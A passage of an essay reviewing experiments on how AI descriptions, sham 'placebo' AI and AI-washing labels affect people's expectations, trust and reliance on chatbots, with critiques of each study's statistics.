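Warm descriptions made people more willing to cooperate with a bot than cold ones did (4.23 against 3.85). People also wrote more to a bot described as warm, averaging 101 words instead of 82, and stayed about four minutes longer. Khadpe and colleagues take this as partial support for assimilation.

The support for assimilation, in which people go on seeing the warmth or coldness they were led to expect, is very partial. Before use, the warm group expected a much warmer bot than the cold group did (3.53 against 2.71). Afterwards, their ratings were close, at 3.64 and 3.50, because people who expected a cold bot had met a polite one and changed their minds. The warm description affected how people treated the bot more than their final opinion of its manner, and it had no significant effect on their intention to adopt the bot.

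The task may explain why the descriptions affected judgements of competence and warmth differently. Participants could judge competence directly by checking whether the bot had found a hotel with a spa for the right dates. They had much less evidence of warmth, because the workers kept their replies neutral, and a courteous sentence about flight times could come from a kind assistant or a calculating one. A description can more easily influence how people interpret such ambiguous behaviour. A warm description also invites conversation, which may matter because people who ask a bot more questions learn more about what it can do and may like it more as a result. Khadpe and colleagues did not test either explanation.

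The researchers also looked for differences in the conversations themselves, sorting the words on both sides into categories such as positive and negative emotion, but found none that were significant. So the ratings probably diverged without the kind of feedback loop proposed for the caring chatbot.

### Small samples and a very good bot

The samples are too small for the exact figures to be reliable. The 0.83-point gap in intention to adopt could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 1.3. Khadpe and colleagues calculated that 25 people per group would be enough to detect a small effect, but they seem to have made a mistake. Detecting the effect size they name (f = 0.05, half of what statisticians usually call small) with five groups would take almost 5,000 people in total. Their 125 would be enough only for an effect about six times that size. They may well have missed effects where they report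 none, such as an effect of warmth on adoption.

It also matters that a hidden person was typing the chatbot's replies. In 2020 a chatbot that could follow a whole conversation about flights was much better than people were used to, so it could easily exceed their expectations. A real chatbot of that period would have misunderstood some requests. Describing it as a toddler might have softened the disappointment, or it might have confirmed people's suspicion that the chatbot was useless. Khadpe and colleagues say that someone should repeat the experiment with less capable agents. A current language model could probably handle this conversation about as well as the hidden workers did, but users now expect that and may not believe that it resembles a toddler.

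### Attracting users and keeping them

Calling a travel bot a toddler might put customers off before they try it. In a third study, Khadpe and colleagues showed one description each to 80 new people, who never used the bot, and asked how likely they were to try it and to use it long term. High-competence descriptions averaged 2.95 out of 5 and low-competence ones 1.5. The trained professional scored highest, at 3.35, while the toddler scored only 1.63 despite being described as warm.

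People also predicted they would be less cooperative towards the low-competence bots and less tolerant of their errors (1.58 against 2.80 on a combined scale). In the first study, people who had used the bot reported the reverse. They were paid to use whichever bot they were assigned, whereas customers can choose not to use a bot that sounds unpromising.

Khadpe and colleagues suggest that designers advertise competence and then lower expectations once the conversation starts, for example by having the bot say it is still learning. None of the three studies tested whether this would combine the two advantages or make people feel cheated.

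All of these outcomes except chat length are ratings. The researchers did not test whether people would follow the bot's advice when it was wrong.

### Machines, tools and companions

"Toddler" and "travel executive" describe how well one bot will do a job. People also hear claims about what language models are in general. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared three such claims. They were loosely based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its mechanism, its purpose or its intentions.

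Three videos, each under five minutes long, presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They had the same narrator and shared much of their material. The machine video explained how a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. The tool video listed uses and gave tips, such as making requests specific. The companion video described language models as social partners with empathy, and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you". In November 2024, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

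| Capacities | After the companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive (such as remembering and reasoning) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional (including intentions and self-awareness) | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised both cognitive and emotional attributions by about half a point. Chen and colleagues worried that people were merely repeating what they had just heard, so they removed the five capacities mentioned in the video, but the effect remained. People had apparently drawn further conclusions from the idea of a companion, although someone trying to guess the "right" answers could have done the same. They had not come to believe that language models have feelings, since the average of 2.15 was still close to the bottom of the scale.

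Compared with watching nothing, watching the machine or tool video did not noticeably change the capacities people attributed to language models. This is a little surprising for the machine video, since a lesson on next-word prediction might make a language model seem less like a mind. Perhaps people had never thought it had much of a mind, so they had little to revise. People did feel more confident about using language models after either video, and more positive about them after the machine video.

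### Human-like words without human-like claims

Critics of AI journalism often object to describing a model as "thinking" or "deciding". The companion video used similar language but also made claims about friendship and empathy, so it didn't test the verbs alone. Two other experiments come closer to doing that.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and wrote two versions of each. For example, they wrote in one version that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants read seven or eight pages in one style. Before and after reading, they answered questions including who is to blame for harm done with AI, whether humans could lose control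 of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

The wording made little or no difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if there is an effect with how probable they are if there is none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this can provide evidence that an effect is absent. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the styles on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no difference on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, which was about whether AI will match human teachers.

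To check whether people's views of AI can change in half an hour, Hou and colleagues gave another group articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society. They also became less confident in safety testing, though that change is harder to interpret because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. The analysis covered 815 people in all.

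Neither trust nor reliance was among the outcomes. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, did ask about trust. They invented 16 products, arranged in pairs such as two drones or two legal advisers, and showed 954 people a short pitch for each product in a pair. One pitch, chosen at random, used human-like language and the other avoided it. People then chose the product they would trust more for themselves, or the one they thought would give better output for its users.

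When people chose for themselves, they picked the product with the human-like pitch 51% of the time (2,544 choices to 2,441). That rules out a large overall effect, at least in this setting. The wording sometimes seemed to matter within particular pairs. People tended to prefer the human-like pitches for personal assistants. For drones, they preferred the plain pitches in one round of the study but not in the next, which used a different kind of human-like language. With so many comparisons, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

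The design also made it hard for wording to determine participants' choices, because they were choosing between different products and many explained their choice by what the product did. One preferred a recommender for hobbies to one for investments because less could go wrong. Someone comparing the risk of losing money with the risk of a dull film recommendation may not care much whether the software is described as "knowing" or "calculating".

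Still, the two experiments agree, and they fit with the others if descriptions change beliefs mainly through what they claim. The word "toddler" implies a good deal about ability, whereas "the model decides" may imply very little to readers who have often seen the phrase. That familiarity is also a reason for caution, because years of hearing such phrases could have shaped people's beliefs even if reading one more article makes no difference.

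### Companions and trust

The companion video made language models seem more human-like, but people who watched it rated their trust in the models' outputs at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 after the tool video. The other two groups fell in between. This looks like the opposite of the 2023 experiment's result, in which the caring description was associated with more trust.

I think the two results conflict less than they seem to, because the warm descriptions were compared with different alternatives. The caring statement led to more trust than a warning about manipulation, but it is uncertain whether it led to more trust than a neutral statement. The companion video led to less trust than the tool video, which was full of practical advice, and this is the only difference in trust that Chen and colleagues single out. Warmth may have had little effect on trust in either experiment, with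 the warning lowering trust in one and the practical advice raising it in the other. The videos' closing lines may also have contributed. The tool video ended on how to use language models "to obtain reliable information", and the companion video on "when we can trust them".

The studies also asked different questions. In the 2023 study, people judged one agent they had just talked to, and they might have taken "trustworthy" to mean well-intentioned. Chen and colleagues asked about the outputs of language models in general, which sounds more like a question about accuracy, and a well-intentioned agent can still be inaccurate.

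Another possible reason is that the 2023 chatbot offered emotional support, which calls for caring, whereas people asked about a language model's outputs may think of factual answers. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, although they varied how a chatbot behaved, not how it was described. They instructed it to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and 58 people talked to every combination. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.31 points on a 7-point scale, while the same step in warmth raised it by 0.60. Warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.31 points, and competence had no significant effect on them.

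So a chatbot can seem much more human without seeming much more reliable, which is roughly what happened with the companion video. People found the chatbot more human-like and felt closer to it when they discussed relationships or lifestyle than when they discussed biology or history, yet they trusted it about equally. This counts only slightly against the emotional-support explanation. Testing that explanation requires knowing whether warmth adds more trust when the topic is personal, and average trust for each topic can't show that.

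For now, the different comparisons and the different meanings of "trust" seem to me the better explanations. An experimenter could test this by keeping the chatbot and its caring and practical descriptions the same, and having some people ask it for comfort and others for facts.

### Whether the videos changed what people did

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to a new sample of 604 people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight factual questions with two options each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictitious language model whose replies the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the government has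 banned diving there.

The companion video again raised the mental capacities people attributed to language models but did not make them follow Theta more. People's answers matched Theta's 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 74.4% after the tool video, 75.1% after the machine video and 75.8% after no video. These differences are well within what chance would produce.

The changed belief may have failed to change behaviour partly because it changed too little. Across all groups, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often. Each extra point on the cognitive scale went with about 18% higher odds of agreeing, while emotional attributions were not significantly related to agreement. The companion video had raised cognitive attributions by about half a point in 2024. Even if the whole correlation were causal, that increase would lift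 agreement from 75% to only about 76.6%, a change far too small for the study to detect.

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a similar split between intelligence and feelings. In the study, 410 people judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and could then change their answers. People took the advice more often if they thought ChatGPT more intelligent, and slightly less often if they attributed more feelings to it. Those who thought it more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general, but were no more likely to follow it. Describing an AI as if it had an inner life could therefore increase the trust people report without making them rely on it more.

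These are correlations, so they can't show that changing a belief would change behaviour. Colombatto and colleagues also note that feelings might matter more if people were seeking advice about relationships or mental health. Chen and colleagues used trivia questions, so their study doesn't test this kind of advice either. The companion video described an AI that understands people, which isn't needed to answer a factual question such as what speed food travels at.

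The machine video did have one effect on reliance. Everyone agreed less with Theta when it contradicted itself, but agreement fell most among people who had watched the machine video, from 87% with consistent answers to 57% with contradictory ones. Across all four groups, it fell from 85% to 62%. Perhaps someone who has just learned that a language model picks each word from a list of likely candidates finds it easier to believe that the model could contradict itself within one paragraph. If so, the lesson about how the model works caused the effect, and just calling it a machine might have had none.

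This wariness would not necessarily have helped. Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones, so a person who rejected more of them would on average lose one right answer for each wrong one they avoided. Across the whole sample, people answered about 45% of questions correctly whether or not Theta contradicted itself, which is worse than guessing. This was partly because many of the questions had surprising answers. People agreed with Theta on 80% of the questions it got wrong and only 71% of those it got right. Wariness could be more useful outside the experiment, where self-contradiction is presumably a better sign of error.

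Using Theta also seems to have lowered participants' ratings of language models' cognitive abilities. Half of the participants rated the models' mental capacities before the questions and half afterwards. Cognitive attributions averaged 5.83 before and 5.41 after among those who had watched the companion video, and 5.33 and 4.79 among those who had watched the tool video. Emotional attributions did not fall. The evidence for a fall is modest, because there was no significant change across the four groups together, and any fall may reflect the poor quality of Theta's answers, which were often wrong and could contradict themselves. The advice in Colombatto and colleagues' study was also often wrong, but it consisted of one-word answers that could not contradict themselves. Their participants rated ChatGPT's intelligence about the same whether they did so before receiving the advice (58.5 out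 of 100) or after it (60.3).

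## Experiments in which people are told of an AI that is not running

The effect of expectation alone is hard to isolate when people use a working chatbot, because its description may change its replies as well as people's opinion of them. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people a choice between a language model with a five-star performance rating and a three-star model with a better energy label. Both were GPT-4o mini. The 68 people who picked the three-star model were less satisfied than the 105 who picked the five-star model (a median of 5.33 against 6.00). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, and it may be one. But everyone chose their own model and had a different conversation, so the two groups may have differed in their tastes or in the answers they got.

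Researchers tell participants that an AI is helping them with a task when no AI is present, and compare this with the same task without the supposed help. Because there is no AI, variation in its answers cannot affect the results. If people do better or rate themselves higher with the supposed help, the cause must be their belief or the props that made the story convincing. Researchers call such a change the placebo effect of AI.

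A sham AI gives no advice, so these experiments can't measure whether people would rely on an AI's advice. The design also works only for AI that would run in the background, for instance by choosing how hard the next question is. It can't be used to study chatbots, because participants would have to exchange messages with them.

### Word puzzles with a pretend assistant

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people 45 seconds to unscramble each set of letters into an English word. Their first experiment had usable data from 255 participants, who read about three versions of the test and then learned which one they had been assigned. The first version offered no assistance. In the second, an AI would supposedly choose easier puzzles after mistakes and harder ones after correct answers. In the third, an AI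 would supposedly read their pulse and emotions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to match. The webcam came on, but nothing analysed the picture, and everyone got the same 20 words in random order.

People told they had the mistake-based AI rated their expected performance higher than people with no assistant, and they also rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. Neither story improved performance. People solved 70.6% of the puzzles with no assistant, 71.1% with the mistake-based story and 67.6% with the webcam story.

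Participants still thought they saw the AI adapting the puzzles. On a scale from 5 to 35 for how well the puzzles adapted to their performance, the mistake-based group averaged 23.5, against 17.4 for the group with no assistant. Participants could have checked by watching what followed each mistake, but in a random order an easier puzzle often follows a mistake by chance, and people may have remembered those occasions best.

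In a second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the webcam AI and 40 without it, and half of them started with each. This time the description raised expectations. Participants expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, and they rated their performance with it higher both before and after the task. They actually solved 24.5 with it and 24.3 without it. On average, their forecast was about right for the AI round and too low for the unaided round. The promise of help may have lowered their expectations of working alone instead of inflating their expectations of working with the AI.

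Kosch and colleagues calculate that the scores were 7.7 times more probable if the AI story had no effect than if it had one. They also found that people who expected the AI to help them more improved more (a correlation of 0.28), and take this as partial evidence that expectation can improve performance. Practice could produce the same correlation. Participants made each forecast just before the round, so someone who was getting better at the puzzles would forecast a better second round and then have one, whether or not they had been told of an AI.

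### An AI described as harmful

In medicine, expecting harm can make a patient feel worse, which is called a nocebo effect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues tried to produce one with a sham AI. They analysed data from 64 people, who each did 400 trials of a letter task in a laboratory. On each trial, a letter appeared for a twentieth of a second before a scribble replaced it, and the participant pressed a key to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it had been.

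Participants were told that an AI was "active" for half of the trials, using electrodes on their fingers to track their stress and adjust the pace. No AI was running, and the pace was random throughout. Before starting, 31 people read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The other 33 read that it had worsened performance and raised stress, and that it was "unreliable" and "risky".

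The negative description did not lower expectations. People rated beforehand, on a 7-point scale, whether they would do better with the AI. Those who had read the negative description averaged about 0.6 points above neutral, and those who had read the positive one averaged about 0.8 (both figures are derived from the researchers' statistical model). Most people in the 2023 chatbot experiment similarly rejected the statement that the chatbot was manipulative.

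The description may have had more effect on how people judged the AI afterwards. By then the negative group had fallen to roughly neutral, while the positive group had stayed at about 0.7. The positive group also gave the higher average on every item of the final evaluation, from making the task easier to potential for future development. Only one of those differences was statistically clear in the sample of 64, so the effect remains uncertain.

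### What changed in people's decisions

People answered slightly faster when they thought the AI was active (604 milliseconds against 611) and were right slightly more often (90.1% against 89.4%). To find out why, Kloft and colleagues used the drift-diffusion model, which treats a quick choice as a gradual gathering of noisy evidence. Imagine trying to tell on a bad phone line whether someone is saying "fifteen" or "fifty". Each moment of sound favours one or the other, sometimes misleadingly, and you answer once the balance has tipped far enough. The model has three main quantities:

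- The drift rate (*v*) is how fast you gather evidence.
- The boundary separation (*a*) is how much evidence you want before answering, so it measures caution.
- The non-decision time is how long everything else takes, such as seeing the letter and pressing the key.

In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*va*)). Raising either *v* or *a* therefore makes people more accurate, but raising *v* makes them faster and raising *a* makes them slower. Researchers can estimate the three quantities from the spread of response times for right and wrong answers.

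When told the AI was active, people gathered evidence faster, were slightly more cautious and spent less time on seeing and pressing, especially if they had read the negative description. Kloft and colleagues had predicted that a good description would make people less cautious and a bad one more cautious, but neither happened. They suggest that people felt more confident with an AI. Another possibility is that people concentrated harder because they thought a machine was monitoring them. That would explain why it made no difference whether the AI was supposed to help or harm, but would less easily explain why the effect also appeared in most of the 10 people who said afterwards that they had never believed in the AI.

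The evidence for any effect on behaviour is weaker than the reported result suggests. The gap of 7 milliseconds has a standardised size of 0.12. If each person's two averages were compared, an effect of that size among the 58 people with usable data would have a p-value of about 0.36. The researchers found a clear effect because they analysed about 22,500 separate responses with a model that allowed people to differ in their overall speed but not in how they reacted to the AI. The gap is also smaller than the effect of practice, which made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment.

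### The online replication

Kloft and colleagues then recruited 95 people online, showed all of them the negative description, and analysed data from 90. Participants only predicted how well they would perform. One group had to answer every question about the description correctly before continuing, while the other could continue regardless of their answers.

| Expected effect of the AI | Could continue regardless | Had to understand |
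|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (4 = neutral) | 5.11 | 4.59 |
| Speed (50 = neutral) | 70.1 | 60.7 |
| Extra correct answers out of 200 | 20.2 | 2.7 |

Many people had evidently not taken in the warning, since making sure that they understood it removed about half of their optimism about performance and speed and nearly all of it about correct answers. Even so, people who had just shown they understood that the AI made users do worse did not, on average, expect to do worse with it themselves. One participant wrote that AI improves our performance, "so I have no doubt that this one will do the same". Participants expressed distrust of the AI, or expected it to get in the way, in only 13 of their 180 explanations.

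All 90 people read the negative description, so the replication can't show how much more they would have expected from an AI described neutrally.

### An ordinary mouse with an AI label

Some companies market computer mice as AI-assisted when the only AI feature is a shortcut button to a chatbot, an example of AI washing. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students used the same ordinary office mouse in three rounds. One round made no claim about AI. In another, a pop-up message said that machine learning would smooth out jerky movements and speed up long ones. In the third, students rested their left hand on a fake sensor that supposedly let an AI adjust the cursor to their pulse and sweat. The researchers staged a connection error to make the story believable, and no student suspected a deception when asked.

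The students clicked back and forth between two targets, 675 times in all. According to Fitts' law (1954), the time needed to hit a target rises steadily with its difficulty, which is measured in bits and increases as the target gets narrower or farther away. The easiest target was 140 pixels wide and 300 pixels away (1.5 bits), and the hardest was 4 pixels wide and 780 pixels away (7.6 bits). Dividing difficulty by time gives throughput, which combines speed and accuracy in one number.

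| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 | <0.001 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 | 0.46 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 | 0.02 or 0.10 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 | 0.68 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 0.29 |

Expectations rose by about two points, and almost no other measure changed. The exception may be usability, which has two p-values because two statistical tests disagreed. Von Felten and colleagues relied on the test that suited their data better and reported no difference. If the ten-point drop for the "biosensor" mouse is real, the description may not have caused it, because students also had to keep one hand on a sensor, and one mentioned having to concentrate on that hand.

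In interviews, students called the "predictive" mouse smoother and faster, and a few complained that it overshot the target. The acceleration they felt didn't exist, and it didn't show up in their questionnaire answers or their clicks.

### What 28 people can rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there was no effect. Von Felten and colleagues chose a sample of 28 to have an 80% chance of detecting what statisticians call a medium effect. Their chance of detecting a smaller effect was lower.

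The finding of "no difference" is fairly strong for pointing performance but weak for how hard the task felt. The published averages and test statistics give a rough range of true differences that would fit the data. For throughput, the AI labels could have slowed people by about 2%, sped them up by about 4%, or had any effect in between. This rules out a 10% improvement but not one of about 1%, the size of the speed gain in the letter task. For workload, the "biosensor" label could have lowered the score by as much as 9 points out of 100 or raised it by as much as 2.

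### Taking risks with a sham headset

Expecting help might make people take more risks, even if it doesn't make them more skilled. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) put a cap of electrodes on each participant and said that an AI would read their brain activity and play inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking. The cap played no sounds. The 27 people analysed played a card game with the cap supposedly on and supposedly off. They saw the cards for a second before a shuffle too fast to follow. Then they turned cards over one at a time, winning 10 or 30 points for most cards but losing 250 or 750 for a bad one. Turning over more cards meant taking more risk, and participants believed that their pay depended on their score.

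Participants expected to score 480 points with the cap on and 347 with it off, but the description had no clear effect on their risk-taking. They turned over an estimated 0.8 more cards per round when they thought the cap was on, on an average of about 18, with a plausible range from 0.4 fewer to 2 more. People who expected a larger gain turned over more cards when they thought the cap was on. Villa and colleagues conclude that expecting to be enhanced increases risk-taking, but they did not randomly assign how much people expected to gain, so this is a correlation among 27 people.

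They also report that people still believed in the cap after using it, but they based this on comparing the answers with a neutral value of 3, when the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale is 4. The average rating was 4.44 for whether people had done better with the cap on and 4.11 for whether the cap had improved their performance. In a sample this small, neither average is statistically distinguishable from 4.

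*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) gives better evidence that a belief about an AI can change a choice. Its two experiments, with 200 and 601 people, use a form of Newcomb's problem, in which people take either a closed box alone or the box and a guaranteed $1. The box holds a prize only if a predictor foresaw that they would take it alone. The odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times higher when people thought an AI was the predictor than when they thought the outcome was random. For example, if a third of people gave it up in the random version, about 63% would do so with the AI. Exchanging messages with a real AI beforehand made no difference. Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect, so the effect probably came from belief in a capable predictor rather than anything special about AI.

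In this task, unlike the anagram puzzles and the mouse task, people can change their result just by deciding to give up a dollar.

### Expectations, ratings and performance

| Sham AI | Expected performance | Ratings after use | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, mistake-based | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| Kosch and colleagues, webcam, separate groups | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
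| Kosch and colleagues, webcam, same people | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| Kloft and colleagues | Higher, even with a negative description | Mostly higher | Slightly better, on weak evidence |
| von Felten and colleagues | Higher | No clear improvement | No clear change |
| Villa and colleagues | Higher | Near neutral | None (the game was rigged) |

Ratings after use seem to depend on the question. When researchers asked people to compare their performance with and without the AI, people often favoured the AI. But all four teams also used the same standard questionnaire on how demanding the task was, and none found a significant difference. Unlike a question about effort, a question that mentions the AI can prompt people to repeat what they already believed, or to say what they think the researchers hope to hear.

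Kloft and colleagues argue that demand effects can't explain their results, because if they did, people who read the negative description would have rated the AI badly and performed worse. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because someone who reads that a new AI is unreliable can still assume that the people testing it want it to work.

The tasks may also have left little room for improvement. People trying to recognise a letter in a twentieth of a second are probably already doing their best. Expecting help might matter more in long, dull work, where results depend more on persistence.

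### Testing real AI products

A company testing an AI feature often compares it with the old version of the product, and users know which one they have. Suppose they rate the old version 60 out of 100 and the AI version 70. If other users had rated a sham version, described as using AI but with no AI running, at 66, only 4 of those 10 points would be due to the AI. Without the sham version, the company can't tell how much of the difference is due to the AI. Medical researchers routinely compare a new drug with a placebo for this reason, but Kosch and colleagues found only four studies with a placebo control when they searched a large library of computing research. Kosch said in Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking* that such controls are needed "to tell apart snake-oil from real innovation".

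The sham experiments show that the problem exists but not how big it is for any real product, because none of them included a working AI. Von Felten and colleagues left one out on purpose, since each student used every version and real help in one round could have affected later rounds. A fuller design would have four separate groups, one for each combination of the AI being on or off and users being told it was on or off. This would measure the effect of the AI, the effect of the belief, and whether the effect of one depends on the other.

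Some results need more protection against expectation effects than others. If a trial finds that an AI tool lets people finish the same work 20% faster, expectation is an unlikely explanation, because sham AIs changed measured performance by about 1% or not at all. But expectation could fully explain a finding that users feel more productive. Kosch and colleagues trust objective measures less because they found that expectation correlated with performance. They recommend also asking people what they expect before the test and adjusting for it in the analysis. This helps only partly, since people who expect more from an AI may differ in other ways too.

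Users would notice if a chatbot were switched off, so testers can instead hide which model is answering. If people prefer the new model only when they know which one it is, the preference comes from the label.

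## Whether a changed belief changes how far people follow an AI's answers

A description that makes people trust an AI more should also make them follow its answers more often if trust and reliance are closely linked. Estimates of that link range from almost zero to nearly perfect, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

### How closely trust and reliance are linked

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists judge whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. In each of 24 cases, the dermatologists marked an answer on a scale from 0 to 100, saw the AI's mark and could then change their own. The researchers had told them the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong in 5 of the cases. The dermatologists also rated how much they trusted the AI.

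Dermatologists' trust in the AI explained 5.8% of the variation in how much weight they gave its advice, a correlation of about 0.24. Using a dermatologist's trust score to predict that weight would typically reduce the error by only 3%, compared with assuming she was average.

Küper and colleagues measured over-reliance and under-reliance separately. When a dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, she ended up with the right answer only 10% of the time. When she was right and the AI was wrong, she abandoned her answer 14% of the time. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to change their answer in both situations. They were probably less stubborn than the 10% suggests, because the researchers counted marks near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion had gone about halfway to the AI's mark but still counted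 as having rejected its advice.

Colombatto and colleagues found a much closer link. Across right and wrong advice combined, trust in ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.58 with how often people took its supposed advice, so it explained about a third of the variation. Their participants answered general-knowledge questions and reversed 58% of the answers that the advice contradicted. The dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's mark on average, and when almost everyone holds back, there is little variation in behaviour for trust to explain. Colombatto and colleagues also asked about trust at the end, so some people may have judged their trust in ChatGPT by remembering how often they had followed it.

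Two other tasks, one medical and one in security, gave conflicting results on whether trust is related to reliance, but neither measured reliance well. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, trust correlated with agreement with the AI at 0.59 for lung cancer treatment and 0.70 for liver cancer treatment. But agreement meant how close the final decision was to the AI's, so it included cases in which the evaluator had already planned the same treatment. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, trust in AI did not correlate with "adherence" to a face-recognition aid. The researchers calculated adherence from how much each person's accuracy improved, so someone who copied the aid's mistakes would have seemed to ignore it.

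In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tracked people's trust in an AI across a series of decisions. Laypeople answered 30 science questions and doctors made 30 diagnoses. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's, and made a final choice, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Their trust after one problem correlated at between 0.80 and 0.95 with how often they switched to the AI's answer on the next.

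That range is so high partly because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions at each trust score and correlated the scores with the average switching rates. If people switched 30% of the time at a score of 3 and 60% of the time at a score of 8, the average would rise with trust, but a guess about any single decision based on the trust score would still often be wrong. So the range can't be compared directly with the dermatologists' 0.24.

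When doctors in the study first disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to switch to its diagnosis if they trusted it more, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, and they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. However, trust was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the switching. A doctor who knows little about a disease may find the AI more helpful, and so both trust it more and switch more often.

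These correlations give a rough idea of how much a description could change behaviour. In the 2023 chatbot experiment, trust differed by about 0.8 standard deviations between people who had read that GPT-3 was caring and people who had read that it was manipulative. If trust caused reliance and the correlation were 0.24, that difference would shift reliance by about 0.19 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 850 people across two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift, far more than most framing experiments have had. If the correlation were 0.58, the shift would be about 0.46 standard deviations, and about 150 people across two groups would be enough.

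### Knowing how a writing assistant works

Rismani and colleagues tested whether understanding an AI helps people catch more of its mistakes. In their experiment, 48 people used a writing assistant that made planted mistakes. One group watched a video that gave only a functional model of the assistant, while the other watched a longer video that added a structural model.

The researchers measured oversight from a log of the writing session. They counted how often people asked for suggestions, what share they accepted, how much of the accepted text they soon deleted and how many instructions they gave the assistant. None of these measures differed significantly between the groups. They also ran each finished cover letter through Grammarly, a program that flags mistakes, and divided the number of corrections by the length of the letter.

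The people who had learned how the assistant worked wrote letters with *more* mistakes, a standardised difference of 0.67. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Faulty suggestions made up a larger share of the suggestions they accepted, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.084). The researchers scored the letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone.

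Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer video may have made people trust the assistant too much. The people who watched it found the assistant easier to use, but the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests, and trust was not among the ratings the researchers compared. Language is another possible explanation, since only 10 of the 24 people in this group were native English speakers, compared with 16 of 24 in the other. The researchers found no sign that this explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but it could still explain some of the mistakes people made in their own sentences.

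In a pilot with eight people, the difference had gone the other way. Faulty suggestions made up 22% of the suggestions that people with the functional model accepted, compared with 11% for people with the structural model. The pilot was too small to show much, but the main study was also small, with 48 people, and its gap of 0.67 could plausibly be anything from about 0.1 to 1.25.

The experiment measured over-reliance but not under-reliance, which would be hard to measure in this task because a writer can reject a good sentence that doesn't sound like her. A high rate of accepting faulty suggestions doesn't prove over-reliance, since some people said they accepted a suggestion and then fixed it, so the mistakes left in the finished letters matter too.

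The machine video's lesson about next-word prediction made people warier of answers that contradicted themselves. Knowing how a model works may help people notice the kind of failure the lesson leads them to expect, but a lesson on how the assistant generates and filters its suggestions gives them no particular reason to look for spelling mistakes.

### An AI that seems to understand its user

Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, asked 462 working adults which of two countries had the larger population. After each answer, an AI recommended the other country. For half the participants, the AI first acknowledged their point of view and said their answer was understandable. For the rest, it just recorded their answer and made the same recommendation. Each person did this six times.

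| | Neutral message | "Understanding" message |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived social intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 3.46 |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 26.3% | 39.4% |

This experiment clearly changed what people did, unlike most of the experiments on descriptions. It also measured the two kinds of error separately. Over-reliance rose by about 8 percentage points, while under-reliance fell by about 13, from 73.7% to 60.6%.

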